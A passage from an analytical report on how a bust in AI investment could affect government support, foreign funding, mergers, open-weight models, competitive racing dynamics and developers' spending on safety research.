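| Buying shares | All 43 deals announced from January 2025 to October 2026 | $30 billion | 8 percent |
| Buying AI services | Pentagon contracts with four developers, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion | 0.2 percent |
| Building computers | System of 100,000 chips planned for Argonne National Laboratory | About $5 billion | 1 percent |
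| Lending or guaranteeing loans | Loan to restart a nuclear reactor that will supply Microsoft | $1 billion | 0.3 percent |
| For comparison | Bank rescue that Congress authorised in 2008 | $700 billion | 194 percent |

The figures for share deals come from Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Many of the deals were in minerals or quantum computing. In the largest, the government bought 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. It paid with grants and other support it had already awarded to Intel, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*, so the deal brought Intel little money it wasn't already expecting. The five hyperscalers spent $30 billion every 12 days in their most recent quarter.

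The Pentagon's contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI were worth up to $200 million each, less than two days of OpenAI's revenue at its November 2026 rate. The Pentagon could afford far more. One percent of a defence budget of about $1 trillion would be $10 billion a year, although serving the Pentagon would use some of the computing that the money paid for.

The Argonne estimate assumes $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking. The Department of Energy announced the system in October 2025, with Nvidia and Oracle as partners. Its Nvidia Blackwell chips would equal roughly 250,000 H100s, about 15 percent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That is enough for serious research, but the laboratory's scientists also need it for other work. A bust could also delay the project because Oracle is involved.

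### The dispute over a federal "backstop"

Loan guarantees are the most likely way for a government to support spending on the scale of the boom, because the government pays only when borrowers default. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025. The Edge Singapore quoted her suggestion that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen".

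According to the Indian business site Storyboard18, Friar said a guarantee would lower OpenAI's borrowing costs and let it borrow more against the same equity. For example, if lenders normally cover 60 percent of the cost of a $10 billion data centre, the owners must find the other $4 billion. If a guarantee persuades lenders to cover 90 percent, the owners need only $1 billion per data centre, so the same $4 billion can support four.

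American budget rules count only the expected loss on a guarantee as its cost. If a fifth of borrowers default and lenders recover 40 percent of what those borrowers owe, the expected loss is 12 cents per dollar. Guaranteeing $360 billion would then cost $43 billion in the budget. But AI companies would tend to fail together, and if half of them defaulted, the loss would be $108 billion.

Friar's remarks caused an uproar, and she withdrew them the same day. On 6 November, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed, as quoted in Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). Unnamed officials then told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg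 Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Sacks's argument works when one company fails because of its own mistakes. It works less well when funding is scarce across the industry, because the companies that would replace the failed one are short of money too. Even then, Alphabet and Meta could probably keep training models, so the government could let OpenAI fail without losing frontier AI development in the US.

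Sam Altman also said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres. But the company had recently asked the government to extend manufacturing incentives to AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*. The existing tax credit for chip factories covers 35 percent of their cost. The same credit would be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data centre, and the government would pay it whether or not anyone defaulted. In January 2026, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren objected that OpenAI seemed to be "privatizing profits" while leaving the public to cover its possible losses (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

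### What officials have said since the sell-off

American officials have not offered AI developers a rescue since the market began to fall. On 22 October Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, dismissed the idea that the boom posed a "systemic" risk (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A month later he blamed the sell-off on Democratic gains in the polls and the threat of higher interest rates. He wasn't worried about Nvidia financing its customers either, according to CBS News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026).

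President Trump suggested that AI companies were too rich to need help. On 20 November he advised towns to demand payment from companies that wanted to build data centres there, saying "They have plenty of money. Take it," according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

But the administration did intervene at Nvidia. Trump said he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly" before it reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. Mancini reports in *Trump Says He ‘Would Have Loved’ an Nvidia Stake* that Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent that day. Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, said in Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* that the government had in effect declared Nvidia too big to fail. Nvidia received no public money, though. Phone calls from a president can help to resolve a leadership scandal, which was Nvidia's problem, but they couldn't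 rescue a company whose customers had stopped paying.

Trump has also privately raised the idea of buying a stake in Nvidia, according to a Semafor report relayed by The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. It is unclear how he would pay for it, since Nvidia, unlike Intel, has no large unpaid grants to convert into shares. A stake in OpenAI might be easier to arrange. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, it emerged in July 2026 that Altman had discussed offering the government 5 percent of the company. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth about $63 billion. If the government paid full price, the money would cover OpenAI's shortfall for well over a year, but if it received the shares as a gift, OpenAI would get no cash.

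A rescue on the scale of 2008 would almost certainly need approval from Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges them to rule one out. Some conservatives agree, including Horowitz in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. But Congress may not keep such a promise in a crisis. The House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, the stock market plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

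Banks had a stronger claim to rescue than AI companies do, because a failing bank can quickly cut off credit to companies that had nothing to do with its mistakes. Albergotti (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that technology companies fail all the time without such consequences. That was before the heavy borrowing of 2026, and Nvidia has since disclosed up to $118 billion of exposure to guarantees, according to Horowitz. If AI defaults threatened banks or insurers, the government might rescue those lenders and let the AI companies fail. That would protect the wider economy without paying for any training runs.

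Less visible support is more likely. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, distinguish overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, from covert ones, such as tax relief and looser rules. They count a bill to speed up energy projects, which the Senate passed in November, as covert support. They also cite the financial regulator's signal that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements. Both changes could make building easier, but faster permits would help most when electricity was the main constraint, and when funding was scarce, a developer would still need someone to pay for the chips.

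### How much Chinese developers depend on the state

Even in China, the state would have difficulty replacing the largest companies' own spending. The latest phase of the central government's chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). The central government also set up an AI fund in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Its venture fund, announced in March 2025, aims to attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, but that is only about $7 billion a year and has to cover several technologies. Alibaba alone planned in early 2025 to spend about $18 billion a year on cloud computing and AI.

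Cheap electricity is another form of support. In 2025, some local governments cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so part of the subsidy only offsets their inefficiency. But the subsidy also helps Chinese chipmakers keep customers while they improve, which matters because American export controls limit the alternatives.

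Like Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax depend on private investors. They raised more than $1 billion in total when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Local government funds also own shares in Z.ai. The state could afford to keep companies of this size going, since they spend a small fraction of what OpenAI does. But officials would have to choose which ones to save, and local governments have had less to spend since the property market slumped.

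### Whether an American bust would help China

The Chatham House commentary *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain from an American bust. American companies short of money would raise their prices and turn to defence contracts. Chinese companies, with more varied funding and cheaper open models, would then win customers in developing countries. Once those countries had built Chinese systems into their infrastructure, switching back would be expensive.

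The commentary attributes the coming bust partly to a plateau in language model performance. That premise now looks wrong, because models' time horizons grew quickly in the first half of 2026. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, because higher interest rates or unpaid debts could put American companies under just as much financial pressure.

A more serious problem is that Chinese developers sell in the same market. In a funding drought, customers may well switch to a cheaper Chinese model. But a demand failure would hurt Chinese companies too, and one that charges very little may have no profit to absorb the loss. The cheapest open models earn even less, since anyone can run them without paying the developer.

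Chinese developers also learn from American ones, by adopting published methods and sometimes by training on the answers of American models. Suppose American developers lead by eight months, and a bust halves their pace while Chinese developers keep theirs. The lead would disappear in 16 months. After that, the Chinese companies would have to find new methods themselves, with fewer chips, and would probably slow down too. An American bust could help China catch up without helping it advance the frontier.

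A smaller American lead could either intensify or ease the race between the United States and China. Many American officials justify rapid building by the need to beat China. On 20 November, Trump put the United States first and China second and said "there really is no third place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). If the American frontier slowed, Beijing would have less catching up to do and might feel able to move more carefully. But if Chinese models matched American ones, Washington would have a new argument for spending public money, and private investors' loss of confidence would no longer restrain the race.

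### Gulf funds as investors of last resort

The oil states of the Persian Gulf invest much of their savings through sovereign wealth funds, which don't answer to nervous private shareholders. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The region's funds managed more than $4 trillion in 2025, but most of that was already invested. The five largest made about $80 billion of new investments across all industries in 2024. If they put half that amount, about $40 billion, into AI each year, they could cover most of OpenAI's shortfall but only about a ninth of the gap in the hyperscalers' 2027 plans.

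These funds have invested in struggling Western companies before. In November 2007, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $7.5 billion into Citigroup, an American bank that had lost heavily on mortgages. Within a year the bank's shares had fallen by almost 90%, and the American government had to rescue it. Gulf investors might therefore step in early in an AI bust, when shares first look cheap, but be less willing to invest if prices kept falling. A recession that lowered the price of oil would also leave them with less to invest.

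Gulf governments usually want more than a financial return, particularly advanced chips and data centres on their own territory. Trump's threat on 20 November to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad could make such deals harder. Bessent said the threat didn't reverse American support for Gulf data centres, because it was aimed at American companies. But American companies are partners in some of the Gulf projects, so it is unclear how the threat would affect those projects.

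A developer that needs money may also accept it from sources it would otherwise avoid. In July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek Gulf investment, although he disliked the prospect of enriching dictators. He thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without that money. Anthropic was growing quickly at the time, and a developer facing bankruptcy would be much less able to refuse a funder's conditions.

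### How state money would change the danger

Public money doesn't necessarily bring public control. The US government's stake in Intel comes with no board seat and no special right to information. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the government no extra information about a dangerous model, but it would give it a financial reason to protect the company. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market research group, compares a government that owns stakes in companies to a referee with a stake in the teams.

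The Nvidia affair suggests that a government can have this conflict without owning any shares. In mid-November, Bessent gave Nvidia ten days to explain whether it had tolerated illegal sales of chips to China. On 22 November he said the answers had not arrived. The next day, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after hearing from senior officials. Trump said a thorough investigation had cleared Huang of wrongdoing, but the administration was helping to restore him while it was still questioning his company.

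A government that buys AI services gains influence over what developers build. Chatham House expects struggling companies to move from chatbots towards autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis. In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic could refuse because it had many other customers, but a developer that depended on the Pentagon for half its revenue would probably have to comply.

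Military work is also more secret, so independent researchers would have fewer chances to find faults. The early American nuclear weapons programme shows the risk. In 1949, operators at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and people living downwind did not find out until 1986. Secrecy can also worsen rivalry, because a foreign government that can't tell what a laboratory has built may assume the worst and speed up its own programme.

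The nuclear programme is also the best example of what direct control can achieve. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without a code. A government that ran its own AI laboratory could likewise order it to stop a training run without worrying about a share price. It could also guard the site, vet the staff and use its intelligence services against foreign thieves, who might otherwise copy a model and remove its safeguards. These advantages are greatest when the state owns the computers. Of the forms of support, this is the one where American plans fall furthest short of what the leading developers already have.

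Loan guarantees would let a government set conditions for AI developers without running a laboratory. When Congress authorised $1.5 billion of guarantees for the carmaker Chrysler in 1979, it required concessions from workers, banks and suppliers. An AI guarantee could similarly require outside testing and better protection against theft, and a developer with no other lender would have to agree. So far the Trump administration has shown little interest in such a bargain. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent told AI companies in September 2026 that the government could not "absolve" them of responsibility. On 12 November, with AI shares falling, the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say this change would protect developers whose models carry out attacks.

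## Who would be left, and whether fewer developers means less danger

If a developer runs out of money and no government rescues it, it can close, merge with a rival, sell its chips or let a larger company hire its staff. Each outcome leaves one fewer competitor. Whether that makes AI safer depends on how hard the remaining developers race each other and on who gets the failed company's researchers, computers and models.

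### How competitors disappear

In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of Inflection, an American start-up that built its own language models, and paid about $650 million to license its technology. Inflection survived, but without most of the people who had built its models. OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024) describes this deal as the pattern for two others that summer, in which Amazon hired most of Adept's staff and Google hired Character.AI's founders. Adept had been valued at $1 billion a year earlier, but Amazon's licence fee of about $330 million and Adept's remaining cash were just enough to repay its investors.

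The company left behind may not last long. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, two years after a deal with Google valued at $2.7 billion (PYMNTS, *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal*, 2026). It filed within a week of the stock market's peak and blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, so the sell-off explains little of its failure.

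Amazon made a similar staff-hiring deal with the start-up Decart in November, but such deals had not yet become common. According to Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing*, private investors still had plenty of money to spend, and one founder estimated that a downturn would have to last about nine months before investors held back. In December, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for a new company, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. At the rate Anthropic was spending in early 2026, that would pay for only about five weeks of research computing. New companies can therefore keep appearing while the number at the frontier shrinks.

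The two best-known purchases of 2026 came before the sell-off, and neither was a rescue. In April, SpaceX secured the right to buy Cursor, a popular AI coding assistant, for $60 billion, or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). It completed the purchase on 14 August. Cursor was growing quickly and wanted chips, and it says in Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor* that the deal will give it the computing power to build stronger models. In September, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

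SpaceX bought Cursor with shares. Deals like that would be harder in a bust because the buyer's shares would be worth less. Start-ups would get cheaper too, but the advantage in buying them would shift to companies with cash or good credit, which are mostly the largest ones.

### What competition authorities could block

Merger law can apply to staff-hiring deals. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, according to its *Summary of phase 1 decision*. It then cleared the deal because many companies were competing to build AI models and Inflection was not putting much pressure on its rivals, according to Foschi's *CMA clear Microsoft’s hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review*. Foschi's consultancy worked on the case.

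That reasoning would be weaker if the target were one of the last five frontier developers. But in a bust, the buyer could also use the "failing firm" defence in American law. The companies must show that the target is likely to fail, that it could not recover through bankruptcy, and that it has looked for a buyer who would do less harm to competition. A developer that had run out of money and had only one interested buyer might well qualify.

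In the United States, companies must notify the authorities of acquisitions above a certain size. A deal consisting of job offers and a non-exclusive licence may not count as an acquisition, but the authorities can still investigate and challenge it, according to Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry*. Mark Meador of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has compared some of these deals to buying a young rival to close it, calling them "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor." According to CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*, the FTC began examining these deals in January 2026, and no authority had reversed one by then.

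These hiring deals are difficult to reverse because a competition authority can block an acquisition but can't order researchers back to a start-up that has no money to pay them. Authorities may also start late. The CMA opened its formal inquiry into Microsoft and Inflection in July 2024, almost four months after Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's staff (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024).

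Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is easier to stop because Nvidia does not expect to complete it until the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials have also looked at the $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that they wanted to know whether Nvidia had offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought Groq's. Neither inquiry has led to a lawsuit.

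### What would happen to open-weight models

Hugging Face hosts more than three million open-weight models. Their makers earn little from them directly, so someone else has to pay for the training. A bust would affect each kind of sponsor differently.

Companies that sell something people use alongside AI models, such as chips or cloud services, have the best reason to keep developing them. Suppose Nvidia spends $500 million on an open model, and customers buy $2 billion of extra chips to run it. If half of that is profit, Nvidia gains $500 million after paying for the model. Alibaba can make the same calculation for its cloud services. In a funding drought, releasing an open model might be even more profitable, because customers would be looking for savings. In a demand failure, the gain would mostly disappear, because customers could run the model on idle chips instead of buying new ones.

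A company whose models sell badly may also release them for free to undercut its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta could afford to give Llama away because selling access to models was not its business. If Meta fell behind in a bust, a free model would cost it little revenue and could draw many customers away from OpenAI when OpenAI badly needed them.

Independent start-ups such as Moonshot and Mistral would find it harder to continue. They could keep their best models private and charge for them, or stop training large ones. Some American start-ups, such as Reflection, depend heavily on Nvidia's money. When Nvidia dismissed Jensen Huang in November, one investor told Newcomer that its funding for the sector might fall to zero. A bust could therefore leave a few large sponsors in control of open-weight AI. Nvidia would also own Hugging Face, the main website, though it has promised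 that developers won't need its chips to use the site, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

Fewer new open-weight models would mean less danger from downloaded models whose safeguards users can strip and whose makers can't switch them off. But it would also add risk by weakening outside scrutiny, because independent researchers can examine a model they have downloaded far more closely than one they can reach only through a company's website. The models already released would stay in circulation whatever happened to their makers.

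### A model of developers racing

The usual argument that fewer developers would be safer comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

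A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The paper calls e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

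s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so the risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
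|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 0.3 | 33 percent | 62 percent | 51 percent |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 percent | 49 percent | 27 percent |

Two teams are safer than five at the same level of enmity. A team with four rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is usually the most helpful way to change the number of teams, and a bust would cause mergers without anyone planning them.

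Extra teams can reduce the danger in one case, when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to keep up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does the same. In a bust, staff from failed companies would bring what they knew to their new employers, so the survivors might understand each other's progress better.

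### Why two desperate survivors may race harder

The table also shows how a bust could raise the risk while reducing the number of teams. Two teams with an enmity of 1 are more dangerous than five with an enmity of 0.3, whatever they know about each other. In the simplest case, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so going from five teams to two reduces the risk only if enmity ends up less than 2.5 times as high as before.

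A bust could well raise enmity that much. A developer with a profitable parent can come second and stay in business, but one close to bankruptcy may lose everything if a rival's model wins over its customers. The managers of a nearly bankrupt developer also have little left to lose from a disaster.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a more detailed model of the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers choose how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Going slowly leaves more time for safety research, but a developer that arrives late is less likely to win the market. In the model, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

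These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose other inputs to match it. The way the risk changes is more informative than its level. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay would reduce the total hazard by at least this much:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is their monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, and κ, about 7.5 percent, measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning. π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times what each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. The hurdle is then 5.0 percent for two developers and 8.3 percent for three.

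Suppose a bust leaves two developers with nothing to fall back on but the prize. Then π is 100 percent instead of 60, and the hurdle is 8.0 percent. They would race almost as hard as three comfortable developers, losing most of the safety gained from having one fewer competitor. They still wouldn't race as hard as five, so Gan's model gives less support than the older one to the fear of two desperate survivors.

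Gan assumes that each developer's computing power keeps doubling every six months, however many developers there are. A bust would probably slow that growth, which would make the race less dangerous. But a survivor that took over a failed rival's chips would have more computing power than Gan assumes.

People also behave this way in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but added to a player's risk of losing out later. The paper attributes unsafe choices partly to the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not just to a taste for risk. All the games had two players, so the experiment can't show whether five players would have done worse. The risk also fell on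 the player who took it, whereas a real catastrophe would harm everyone.

If fewer companies were left, they could more easily agree to slow down. With five companies, ten pairs of rivals must trust each other, but with two there is only one pair. In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows almost to a halt by itself, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, but if a rule makes all three do so, it falls to 6 percent. But an agreement might break competition law. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

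Even if only two companies were left, they might not agree to slow down. In the two-company model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), both can keep racing at full speed even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

Sharing discoveries could also end the race. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. This is consistent with the finding that knowledge makes racing worse, because a team that knows only that a rival is ahead is encouraged to cut corners, which it wouldn't need to do to catch up if it had the rival's methods. Releasing a model's weights months later, without the methods used to train it, would help much less.

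### The dangers of a small field

In both models, the winner's success counts as a good outcome. But if only one or two companies had the most capable AI, their managers would have great power over everyone who relied on it. They could decide which businesses and governments might use it and on what terms, and nobody else would have a comparable system to resist them with. A government that wanted to misuse AI would also have fewer companies to win over. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon could look to other developers and critics of the Pentagon's plans could take their business to Anthropic, but neither would have a choice if only one supplier were left.

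The industry was closely connected before the sell-off. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites the CMA's count of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA worried, among other things, that companies would use their control of chips or data to shut out competitors. A bust would give them more chances to do so, because start-ups short of money would have to accept their terms.

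Concentration also creates a single point of failure. A hidden flaw in one model affects a fifth of users if five developers share the market equally, and all users if one developer serves everybody. If each model is equally likely to be flawed, the average number of people affected is the same in both cases, but failures are rarer and much larger with a single developer. That is worse if hospitals, banks and power companies can cope when some of their systems fail but not when all of them fail at once.

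Having fewer developers would lower the chance of an accident that would be catastrophic wherever it started. If each developer has a 2 percent chance of causing one in a given year, the combined chance is almost 10 percent a year with five developers and about 4 percent with two. This assumes that the survivors are as careful as the companies that failed, but surviving a bust would depend on a company's cash and its parent company rather than its caution.

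A bust might barely affect some of the least careful projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could have afforded a frontier model, so they matter mainly if powerful models become cheap.

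Rivals also check one another, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's models and published the faults they found. With fewer developers, fewer outside experts would have the computers and experience to do such tests, and an employee who reported a danger would have fewer places to work afterwards. But racing makes companies secretive, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, so two survivors that stopped racing might reveal more than five that were still competing.

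### Models and chips at bankruptcy prices

A bankruptcy court tries to get as much money as possible for creditors, which can put a model in the hands of a careless buyer. Character.AI is a small example. CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) reports that Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology, and that others may offer more. If nobody wants to run the platform, Character.AI will close it. Disney has already hired some of the staff, and the agreement makes them available for a limited time to keep the platform operating safely, but a buyer who wanted only the technology wouldn't need them.

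A frontier model would be much more dangerous to sell. Training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a set of files that a buyer can copy in hours and run on rented chips. A buyer who removed the safeguards would save the cost of maintaining them. American bankruptcy law provides for an ombudsman when a sale threatens customers' privacy, but judging what a model can do isn't part of that official's job. The government can block some sales to foreigners on security grounds, but that power doesn't cover sales to reckless American buyers.

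Creditors would usually do better by selling to a large technology company, which could pay more and would want to protect its reputation. The danger is greater when all of those companies are short of money too. The danger fades with time, whoever bought the model, as other developers learn to match it cheaply.

Cheap chips pose a slower threat, because a buyer still needs skilled researchers to train a model on them. But the same bust would put many of those researchers out of work. Large companies would hire the best known, as Microsoft did with Inflection's, but others might join any project that could still pay them, including one they wouldn't have considered during the boom.

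## Whether safety work would be cut first

Safety research is a tempting cut for a developer that is short of cash, because it rarely brings in revenue. Philanthropists also pay for much of the independent research, and governments run institutes that test models. A bust would affect each of these three sources of funding differently.

### Safety work that customers pay for

Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on a team that looks for signs that its models deceive people. Closing the team would start saving that money immediately, while any harm may come years later and fall mostly on people outside the company. Closing a sales team would also save money, but it would start to reduce revenue within months.

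Some safety work helps sell the product. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A bank won't let an AI agent make payments if a stranger's email can trick it into sending the money elsewhere. In a bust, a developer would probably keep paying to fix that flaw. But it would have less commercial reason to study dangers that only later models might pose, or to delay a profitable release.

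Safeguards also use computing power. In early 2025, Anthropic tested filters that block requests for help with dangerous weapons, and found that they raised the cost of running a model by about 24 percent. At that rate, they would add about $570 million to the $2.4 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. A year after the tests, Anthropic had a version that added only about 1 percent, or $24 million. A company in financial trouble is much more likely to keep the cheaper filters.

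Anthropic's founders could resist shareholders who wanted less spending on safety. Together they control 50.1 percent of the votes on important matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and the company has warned investors that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests. But voting control wouldn't give the founders money for computers. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Managers who believe that would be very reluctant to cut the research that makes models more capable.

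### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

The technology slump of 2022 offers some evidence about what companies cut first. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and dismissed about half its staff within days. Only one person remained on the team that studied bias and other harms in Twitter's algorithms. But the much larger trust and safety department, which dealt with abuse, lost about 15 percent of its staff, according to Yoel Roth, its head at the time.

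Later cuts went deeper, and by May 2023 Twitter had lost 80 percent of its trust and safety engineers, according to figures it gave Australia's online safety regulator. Judging by Musk's figures, the company as a whole had shrunk by about as much.

Two months before its first mass layoffs, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. It said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. Meta's share price had more than tripled in the year before that, so a shortage of money can't explain the second decision.

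Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020, that a reorganisation cut it to seven in October 2022, and that Microsoft dismissed the remaining members in early 2023. Yet Microsoft said in May 2023 that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full time. A year later the total was above 400.

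| Company and period | Group | Cut to the group | Cut to the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | Ethical AI team | All but one person | About 50 percent |
| Twitter, November 2022 | Trust and safety | About 15 percent | About 50 percent |
| Twitter, October 2022 to May 2023 | Trust and safety engineers | 80 percent | About 80 percent |
| Meta, autumn 2022 | Responsible Innovation team | Disbanded | 13 percent |
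| Microsoft, early 2023 | Ethics and Society team | Disbanded | Just under 5 percent |

Companies therefore cut small advisory teams first, but the larger departments that kept products usable lost the same share of their staff as the rest of the company, or a smaller one. The sample is biased because reporters write about teams that close and not about those that survive. Most of these teams also worked on bias, privacy and abuse. No frontier developer has yet gone through a bust with a large group working on catastrophic risks, so the record can't show how such a group would fare.

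### OpenAI's promise of computing power

The best-known promise to protect research on catastrophic risks failed during a boom. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date", to be used over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that, and that OpenAI's managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

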